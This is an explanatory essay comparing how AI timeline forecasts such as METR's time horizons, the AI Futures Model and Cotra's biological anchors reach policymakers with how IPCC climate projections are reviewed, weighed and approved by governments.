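# How AI timeline forecasts reach policy without an assessment like the IPCC's

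## What timeline models are and what counts as policy uptake

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outperforming people at every task. Research groups, academic surveys, prediction markets and AI companies produce them. Legislators, officials and company leaders read them, and some act on them. Climate projections usually reach such readers through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose report summaries governments approve line by line. AI forecasts have mostly reached them directly. Tracing how these forecasts affect policy requires identifying which kind of forecast a reader saw and defining what it means for a government or company to "use" it.

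### Timelines, takeoffs and scenarios

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, defines timelines as how long people expect AI to take to reach various transformational milestones. A date is of little use without its milestone, because forecasts for different milestones can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

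A timeline model is a quantitative model that outputs a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. One example is the timelines part of the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in California. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do almost everything. In its calculations, the model defines an automated coder as an AI that, working alone on 5% of the project's computing power, is as productive as the human coders would be with no AI help.

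The December 2025 version estimated the date of that milestone from the 50% time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to try the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task for a human, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is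 the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, so they don't represent all of a professional's work, and the fair human comparison is a newcomer such as a freelance contractor. METR (2026) put the error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new measurements. These included much longer and more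 open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse where the work called for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working on their own completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison with METR's results is imperfect because the tasks and the tests of success differ, and OpenAI's rates had at least doubled since March. Still,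 the figures are good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as equivalent to two days of a researcher's job.

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster also needs the time in which the horizon doubles, d, and the horizon that the milestone requires, R. If growth is exponential and today's horizon is H, the wait is d × log2(R/H). Forecasters can roughly estimate d from data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019, perhaps less since 2024. R is largely a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, cut his requirement (at 80% reliability) from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was then using, that change shortens the wait by log2(3), or about 1.6,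 doublings, which is a little over six months.

The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for doublings that get easier as horizons lengthen. Its developers run it many times with different parameter values, and the spread of resulting dates is the forecast. They say that only some of the values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, against 8 in the simpler alternative. Changing just one of the 33, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could shift the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project added two other measures in August 2026, the speedup that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI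 companies.

Takeoff models cover the period after the one timeline models forecast. They describe how fast AI improves once it can do much of the work of AI research, and their main output is a duration. In the later stages of the AI Futures Model, the outcome depends heavily on whether each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research comes sooner than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes b times as long as the one before. If b is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, T / (1 − b), which is twice T when b is 0.5 and about 3.3 times T when b is 0.7. If b is above 1, progress slows down unless something else, such as more computing power, speeds it up. Counting only improvements in the AI's research taste (its skill at choosing directions and experiments), the median b in the December 2025 version was 1.2, but b was below 1 in 38%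 of the simulations. The model therefore produces some takeoffs that last a few months and others that fizzle out. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines.

A scenario essay is a dated narrative of one possible future, sometimes backed by a timeline or takeoff model. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. It mixes numerical predictions with storytelling, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later checked both against events. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios and ten endings, ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test their plans against them. A scenario essay has to date its events whether or not the author thinks any particular date is likely, and a hurried reader can easily mistake those dates for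 the author's forecast.

### Medians, ranges and conditions

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave three dates for the arrival of the automated coder: mid-2027 as his 10th percentile, mid-2032 as his median and 2085 as his 90th percentile. He thought it as likely as not to arrive by the median date. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile holds 80% of his probability and extends five years before the median but more than fifty years after it. An official who remembers only "2032" would miss the one-in-ten chance that the automated coder arrives before mid-2027 and the one-in-ten chance that it arrives after 2085.

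With Lifland's own parameters, the model's median was late 2030. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Both dates were current in the same week, so a citation should make clear whether it means the model's result or Lifland's forecast.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not been clear whether its dates were for what would actually happen or for what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition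 matters more to a government than the date, because the government might decide to impose a slowdown. If it did, and no such AI arrived in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

Forecasters also use a different kind of condition, evidence about the present, and the resulting forecast is only as reliable as that evidence. After METR estimated that research at the AI company Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical pace, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later again.

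### Three degrees of uptake

Policy uptake is the use of a forecast by legislators, officials or company leaders, and it comes in three degrees. At the lowest, someone in office reads or cites the forecast. At the next, the forecast prompts a hearing, a parliamentary question or a bill. At the highest, a date, number or threshold from the forecast appears in a rule, a budget or a company's safety framework. These degrees measure how far a forecast gets into policymaking, not whether it changed a decision, since a minister can read a forecast and disbelieve it. Forecasters' own advice does not count as uptake either. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause, which remains advocacy until someone with the power to act takes it up.

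Higher degrees of uptake require stronger evidence. An official's own words are enough to show that he read a forecast. They are also enough for the second degree if he names the forecast as his reason for calling a hearing or drafting a bill. For the third, either the instrument or its supporting papers must cite the forecast, or the people who drafted the instrument must have said on the record that the number came from it. A speech praising a forecast, followed a year later by a rule with a similar date, is not enough for the third degree.

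Press reports can support the first two degrees when the reporter quotes the official or names a source, but they are second-hand, and details can change in the retelling. Newsroom America, relaying another outlet's account of METR's work, wrote that the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, but the original paper's figure was seven months. The error is understandable, since some later estimates are close to four months, but errors like this can end up in briefing notes.

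A resemblance between a forecast and a policy is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it is more likely with borrowing than without, and in this field matches are easy to find. The AI Futures Project's December post alone lists AI companies' dates of 2027 and 2028, a forecasting aggregate at 2030, and models and surveys whose medians, when first published, included 2034, 2040, 2047 and 2050. A budget that plans up to 2030 would match one of these even if nobody in the ministry had heard of any of them. Officials and forecasters may also have drawn on the same chart or company announcement. Forecasts can also borrow from policy. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' storylines, governments in 2028 ban open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that appeared in a real American order in 2023. An odd term or a copied mistake would be stronger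 evidence than a round number, though even that is mainly a reason to look for documents that show the borrowing.

### Four things that people call review

When a forecast is said to have been "reviewed" before an official saw it, this most often means that the author invited comments. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of that company's date, thanks eight people for comments or discussion, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. Such readers know the subject and catch real errors, but the author chooses them and may ignore them. They also come from what Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as a small world. It can also be unclear how much they read. When titotal, a pseudonymous critic of *AI 2027*, wrote that some of its reviewers saw only bits of it, a commenter objected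 that one reviewer, the AI critic Gary Marcus, had received the full draft, and that "read" would be the better verb.

In journal peer review, an editor, not the author, chooses the referees and can refuse to publish. The referees judge one manuscript and have no duty to compare it with competing studies. In an expert assessment, an appointed body gathers the available studies, weighs them against one another and states how confident it is in each finding. In government approval, delegates agree to the wording of a summary. Their agreement makes it harder for their ministers to disown the summary later, but it does not test the underlying calculations. The IPCC combines expert assessment with government approval.

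METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single influence on the November forecasts, but despite its title, it is not an assessment in this sense. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside one company and reported their own findings. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and described what was missing as far as it could. Invited comments are usually less candid, but outsiders still cannot repeat METR's weighing of the evidence.

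### A hard case: compute thresholds in law

Several laws single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same figure in its definition of a frontier model.

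Training computation is also the central variable in compute-based timeline reports, such as the biological anchors report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. These reports estimate how much computation a capability needs and then when that much will be affordable. A legal threshold contains only a quantity. It applies whenever a developer crosses it, so it works equally well for a legislator who expects transformative AI in 2027 and for one who never expects it. Deriving a date from a threshold requires a growth rate. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, for instance, the tenfold gap between the European and the American figures would correspond to about 20 months. The laws contain neither a growth rate nor a claim that 10^26 FLOP is enough for an automated coder or any other milestone on a forecaster's list.

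A compute threshold is not by itself uptake of a timeline. Regulators may have got the idea of counting operations from research that ties computation to capability, but that link is older and broader than any forecast of when a capability will arrive, and showing that they drew on that research would still require a document. A threshold would count as uptake if the drafters' papers showed that they chose the number because a named forecast predicted a dangerous capability at that scale by a certain year, or if the law raised the threshold on a schedule taken from such a forecast.

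## How climate projections pass through the IPCC before they reach governments

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988 to review climate research for governments. It has 195 member countries, and it runs no climate models and makes no forecasts of its own. Volunteer scientists write its reports in three working groups. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, compares climate models with one another, weighs them against other evidence and states how confident it is in the result. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, so their governments share ownership of the text. These four steps are separate, and a forecast can go through some of them without the others.

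One projection that went through this procedure is the warming expected by the end of the century if greenhouse gas emissions stay very high. Working Group I's 2021 report, part of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, gives a figure of 3.5°C, with a range of 2.4°C to 4.8°C, for 2081–2100 compared with 1995–2014.

### From model runs to a reviewed draft

That figure began as computer simulations in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs. For the project's sixth round, CMIP6, the inputs included a set of scenarios for future emissions. The very high one is labelled SSP5-8.5. The 5 identifies a storyline about society and the economy, and the 8.5 is roughly the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Since every group starts from the same emissions scenario,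 differences between their results come from the models and from chance fluctuations in the simulated weather. The AI timeline models of METR and the AI Futures Project, by contrast, differ in milestone, inputs and structure all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changes the forecast date.

Modelling groups and other researchers then publish papers about the runs, and IPCC authors work from those papers. Under Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work (IPCC, 2018), authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, industry and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social networks and broadcasts are not acceptable at all. Much of the AI timeline literature consists of blog posts and project websites, so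 an author bound by these rules would have to ignore it or wait until somebody published it in another form. The IPCC also sets a cut-off date, and for the 2021 report authors could cite only papers that a journal had accepted by 31 January of that year.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's bureau, which the member governments elect, selects them. The bureau must aim for a range of views and regions and a mix of new and experienced authors. Nominations for the Sixth Assessment closed in October 2017, according to the IPCC, and the bureaus made their selections three months later. For Working Group I they chose 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors. Of these 234 people, 63% had never worked on an IPCC report and 41% came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition. Another 517 people supplied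 material as contributing authors. The chapter on future warming had two coordinating lead authors, 13 lead authors and three review editors.

Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment in writing once more on the final draft of the summary. *Climate change widespread, rapid, and intensifying* (IPCC, 2021) gives the number of comments at each stage for the 2021 report, which cited over 14,000 works.

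| Stage | Reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final distribution | Governments | 3,158 |
| Total | | 78,007 |

These comments came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, according to an IPCC diagram. The IPCC later published the summary in the name of 195 governments, most of which had sent no comments.

IPCC authors can reject a comment on a draft, but the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses once the report is final, whereas an AI forecaster who invites comments can simply ignore them. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who must ensure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment. Where significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. They also report in writing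 to the governments. Until the report is final, the drafts are confidential and nobody may quote them. This keeps half-reviewed numbers out of circulation, though the underlying papers are public and officials can read them at any time.

Even review on this scale misses errors. For SSP5-8.5, the executive summary and main table of the chapter on future warming give a range of 2.4°C to 4.8°C, but a paragraph in the body gives 2.6°C to 4.7°C. A much more serious error appeared in the 2007 report of Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change. One chapter stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, relying on a report by the conservation organisation WWF instead of a journal study. The IPCC admitted the error in 2010 and adopted a protocol for handling alleged errors the next year. The protocol lets the IPCC correct only mistakes that authors could have avoided with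 the information they had at the time, so new evidence has to wait for the next report.

### Weighing the hot models

How much a model warms under SSP5-8.5 depends heavily on its climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An unusual number of models in the CMIP6 round had very high sensitivities. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest post by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and others, reports that 18% of CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5°C and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round.

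In some models, the increase arose because modellers had used satellite observations to correct errors in simulated clouds outside the tropics, and the corrected clouds amplified warming more strongly. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues give this explanation with medium confidence in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, another chapter of the 2021 report. Making a model's clouds more realistic can therefore make its temperature projections less reliable.

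Other evidence favoured lower values. Some of the hot models failed to reproduce the recorded warming, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. Forster and colleagues combined the temperature record, evidence from ancient climates, an understanding of the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, and emergent constraints, which are statistical relationships across models between climate sensitivity and something scientists can observe. Their best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Some models with low sensitivity also simulated ancient climates poorly.

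Previous IPCC reports had mostly relied on what climate scientists call model democracy, which gives every model equal weight and treats the spread of results as the uncertainty. This had worked tolerably well because the range of the models happened to agree with the other evidence. The range of the CMIP6 models did not, so Lee, Marotzke and colleagues stopped using model democracy to project global temperature in *Future Global Climate*, the chapter on future warming.

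They began with three published methods that adjust the CMIP6 projections according to how well the models reproduce past warming. They averaged the three results percentile by percentile: the three 5th percentiles, the three medians and the three 95th percentiles. Separately, they ran an emulator, a very simple climate model with two layers, whose settings they chose to match the assessed climate sensitivity. Then they averaged the two, again percentile by percentile. Written as a formula, the assessed warming at percentile p is

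G(p) = ½ × [C₁(p) + C₂(p) + C₃(p)] / 3 + ½ × E(p),

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the three adjusted projections and E is the emulator. Each of the adjusted projections counts for a sixth of the result and the emulator for half.

This method involves a good deal of judgment. The equal weighting is a choice, and the emulator reproduces a climate sensitivity that a panel of authors settled on. Averaging percentiles is at least a cautious way to combine the evidence. Multiplying the two halves' probabilities would give a narrower range, but it would count some evidence twice, because the halves are not independent and both rely partly on the same temperature record.

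The table compares the raw model projections with the assessed figures. Temperatures are for 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, and the ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | Raw CMIP6 models | 2021 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity above 5°C | 18% of models | Chance of 5% or somewhat more |
| Warming with very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) | 2.7–5.7°C | 2.4–4.8°C |
| Warming with low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | 0.6–2.0°C | 0.5–1.5°C |

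With very high emissions, the upper end drops by 0.9°C and the lower end by 0.3°C. Hausfather and his co-authors also found that, depending on the scenario, the average assessed warming in 2100 was 0.2°C to 0.7°C below the average of the raw models, a reduction of 15% to 29% in the warming after 2015–2020. An official who had averaged the newest and most sophisticated models would therefore have planned for too much warming. Discarding the hot models would also have been a mistake, because Lee and colleagues kept them to describe an outcome that is extremely unlikely but can't be ruled out.

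The same chapter gives dates, which are easier to compare with AI timelines. Under the middle scenario, SSP2-4.5, the central estimate is that average warming since 1850–1900 passes 1.5°C in the 20-year period 2021–2040, whose midpoint is around 2030. The very likely range for the midpoint is about 2021 to 2046. An IPCC special report in 2018 had given a likely range of 2030 to 2052, so the central estimate had moved to the early part of that range. Lee and colleagues attributed about half of the difference to a higher estimate of past warming. They attributed the other half to near-term warming that is faster in most scenarios than the current rate, which the 2018 report had extended in a straight line. The chapter gives the new date, the old one and the reasons for the change on the same page.

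The IPCC supplied assessed series only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers who needed rainfall, daily extremes or regional temperatures had to go back to the raw models. In *Climate simulations*, the *Nature* comment that the guest post explains, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned that findings of climate change "worse than we thought" were often due to the hot models. As a shortcut, they recommended keeping only models with a transient climate response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. This response is the warming a model shows when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. The selection roughly reproduces the assessed global warming but discards 40% of the models. Alternatively, researchers can use every model by studying what happens at 2°C of warming, whenever it comes.

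### Stating confidence in fixed terms

IPCC authors express uncertainty in calibrated language. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, depends on how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. Confidence can differ between the two ends of a single likelihood range. Forster and colleagues have high confidence in the bottom of their very likely range for climate sensitivity, 2°C, but only medium confidence in the top, 5°C, because the combined evidence cannot yet rule out higher values.

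Someone also has to judge how likely a range of model results is to contain the real outcome. The IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports gave similar ranges for future warming under comparable scenarios, but the 2013 report called its ranges only "likely" because it did not assume that the spread of the models covered all the uncertainty. The 2021 report had more kinds of evidence to draw on and called its ranges "very likely". Lifland made the same kind of judgment when he set his own date for the automated coder later than his model's to allow for mistakes in the model, but he did so as a single forecaster, with no rule about what evidence he needed first.

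IPCC authors settle on these terms by debating until they agree, rather than by voting. Lead authors must record valid scientific views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends that AI researchers work this way.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC distinguishes three kinds of endorsement. Approval means that government delegates have discussed and agreed to every line, and it applies to Summaries for Policymakers. Adoption means that they have agreed section by section, and it applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings. Acceptance applies to the full chapters and means that delegates have not discussed every line but agree that the chapters present a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of their subject.

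The 3.5°C for very high emissions appears in a chapter that governments accepted. The figure in the summary, which they approved line by line, is 4.4°C, with a range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C. It is higher because it is measured from 1850–1900 and so includes the 0.85°C of warming that occurred before or during the chapter's later baseline period. The approval session for the 2021 summary began on 26 July and took two weeks, online because of the pandemic. The full report is about 2,500 pages long and the summary about 30, so governments review little more than 1% of the text line by line.

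Scientists attend the session, and the procedure calls for consulting the coordinating lead authors to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. Once a working group approves the summary, the full panel of governments can accept it or note disagreements but cannot rewrite it. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to correct grammar, make minor edits, or make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the consistency changes in writing. This rule is awkward because it lets wording that diplomats negotiated affect the scientific text behind it, though the published list shows readers where that happened.

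Ministers find it harder to disown the 4.4°C figure after governments have spent two weeks negotiating the 30-page summary, though the negotiation doesn't make the figure more accurate. The summaries must also be "policy-neutral", which makes them easier for governments with opposed policies to approve. No AI forecast in the previous section has been through a similar approval process, so an official who dislikes Lifland's date can choose someone else's.

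### Cuts, delays and an absent government

Delegates work by consensus, so one or two determined governments can block a sentence until the others agree to change or remove it. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions. Some governments objected to figures in the draft showing emissions by country income group, partly because such groupings might be used against them in the negotiations that led to the Paris climate agreement, and delegates removed the figures. They also cut most of the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the chapter it summarized, complained in an open letter to the working group's co-chairs that almost three-quarters of the passage was gone.

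The deletions did not affect the underlying chapters, where anyone could still find the figures. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who helped write the report, had some sympathy for the delegates. They argued in *Science* that summer that the choice of how to group countries has political consequences even when every number in the chart is correct. This is a fair point about categories, but a weaker excuse for cutting findings about which international agreements have worked. Those findings were assessments of evidence, and ministers who read only the summary missed them.

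An assessment cycle also takes years. The IPCC decided in February 2015 to produce a Sixth Assessment Report. Working Group I's part came out in August 2021, three and a half years after its authors were selected, and the Synthesis Report followed in March 2023. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first estimated, AI time horizons would double six times in three and a half years. The delay left a gap even in climate science, where the hot models' results were circulating from 2019 and governments could read about them for about two years without the IPCC's correction.

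The seventh cycle has started more slowly. It began in July 2023 with the election of a new bureau under Jim Skea, a British energy researcher. In February 2025 governments meeting in Hangzhou agreed on the outlines of the three working group reports but not on when to deliver them, and they failed again to agree on dates in Lima that October. Many governments wanted the reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris agreement. Others objected that a shorter schedule would shut out research and reviewers from developing countries. By autumn 2026 none of the three reports had come out.

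The United States sent no delegation to Hangzhou, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC along with dozens of other international bodies. In practice this ends American participation and funding, though the IPCC counts any country in the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization as a member. American scientists can still write chapters, because observer organisations as well as governments can nominate authors, and a group of American universities has done so. The withdrawal therefore weakens the American government's commitment to the findings more than it hurts the science. An American administration will find it easier to disown the next summary if no American delegate has agreed to it.

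### Two climate forecasts that went round the process

Climate scientists presented projections directly to politicians before the IPCC had written anything. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. He also showed the senators his institute's climate model projections for three emissions scenarios. The hearing made the front page of *The New York Times*. A month later Senator Tim Wirth introduced a bill on energy and global warming, but he had helped arrange the hearing and was already interested in the subject, so the timing doesn't show that Hansen's projections prompted it.

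A journal had accepted the paper behind Hansen's projections and published it that August, but the projections had not been compared with other models or weighed against other evidence. His 99% applied to the warming that had already occurred, and a listener could easily have carried it over to the projections, which had no such number attached. The model's climate sensitivity was 4.2°C. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and a best estimate of 2.5°C. Hansen's figure was near the top of that range, and it would lie just above the likely range in the 2021 report.

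Hausfather and three co-authors later compared old climate projections with observed warming. The scenario that Hansen had considered most plausible projected warming about 50% faster than what occurred over the following three decades, mainly because some greenhouse gases, including methane and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, increased less than he had assumed. An assessment in 1988 might have lowered his estimate of climate sensitivity, but it probably would not have caught the emissions error, since the IPCC's 1990 projection was also too warm for much the same reason. Hansen was right that the warming was real and would continue. The senators who believed him were better informed than those who waited two years for the IPCC, and would have gone wrong only if they had planned around the exact rate of warming he projected.

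The other case ran in the opposite political direction. In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, picked John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write a report on greenhouse gases and the American climate. All five were known for doubting mainstream assessments of climate risk. They worked for about two months, and the Energy Department published the report in July, on the day that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding. That finding held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and it was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The EPA cited the report in support of its proposal before any outside scientist could comment on the report.

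The five authors argued that climate models exaggerate warming and disagree widely about climate sensitivity. Both criticisms are partly valid for the raw CMIP6 ensemble, but much less so for the IPCC's 2021 projections, in which the IPCC had already reduced the influence of the hot models for these reasons. A reader who knew only the Energy Department's report could not easily have told that the criticism was partly out of date.

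More than 85 scientists responded to the Energy Department's report in early September with a joint critique of more than 400 pages. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government on science, had started a separate study in August. It examined the evidence behind the 2009 endangerment finding rather than reviewing the department's report point by point. By mid-September the Academies had concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. Their committee could finish in about six weeks because it could draw on decades of assessments. Anyone trying to check an AI timeline that quickly would have no comparable body of work to start from.

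Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the department under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires official advisory groups to have a balanced membership and to open their meetings and records to the public. The department disbanded the five-member group in September 2025. In January 2026 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up and ran the group. He did not rule on whether the report's science was right.

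The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026 even though the Energy Department's report had been discredited. The agency had used the report in its proposed rule, but in the final rule it relied instead on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions on account of global climate change. The review and the lawsuit probably helped make the report a liability, though the agency may simply have thought its legal argument was stronger.

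## Compute-based reports and takeoff models in the plans of funders and AI companies

Two of the most discussed AI forecasts of the early 2020s came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff wrote the forecasts to help it decide how urgently to spend money on AI risk, then published them online. Both had more outside review than most AI forecasts, but no appointed body compared them with rival estimates, the way IPCC authors did with the hot climate models.

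### How the biological anchors report arrives at a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows how much computation training it would require, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

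| Anchor | What training the AI would resemble | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to about age 30 | 10^24, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | From about 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | In between | 30% |
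| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | Up to about 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | About 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | About 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The three neural network anchors have most of the weight, and Cotra calculated them with one formula:

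training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation that the AI performs in one subjective second, the equivalent of a second of human thought. Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed ten times as much for the AI. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much subjective time passes before the AI gets feedback on how well it did. K × P^α is the number of rounds of feedback that a network with P parameters needs in training, and her central value for P was about 3 × 10^14. Since the result is proportional to H, lengthening the horizon from one second to four months multiplies the training computation by about ten million, which accounts for the whole range from 10^31 to 10^38. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a finished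 model can complete, which is a different quantity despite the similar name.

The weighted anchors give a distribution with a median of about 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. In Cotra's model, three trends close that gap. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount needed at about the same rate, and companies spend more on their largest training runs. Spending rises quickly until a single run costs about $200 billion, and then by about 3% a year.

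Astral Codex Ten's long blog summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives Cotra's result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her own median was 2050. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her best-guess model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050.

In a simplified calculation, changing one input moves the date by about nine years. If effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a constant factor g each year, closing a 10^12-fold gap takes 12 / log10(g) years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the growth that Cotra expected at a factor of 3.6 a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms. That gives 21.6 years from 2020, or about 2042. (Her model's median is later, mainly because it includes a slowdown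 in spending growth.) Later data put algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 a year. Replacing 1.3 with 3 and changing nothing else raises g to 8.3, which gives 13 years, or 2033.

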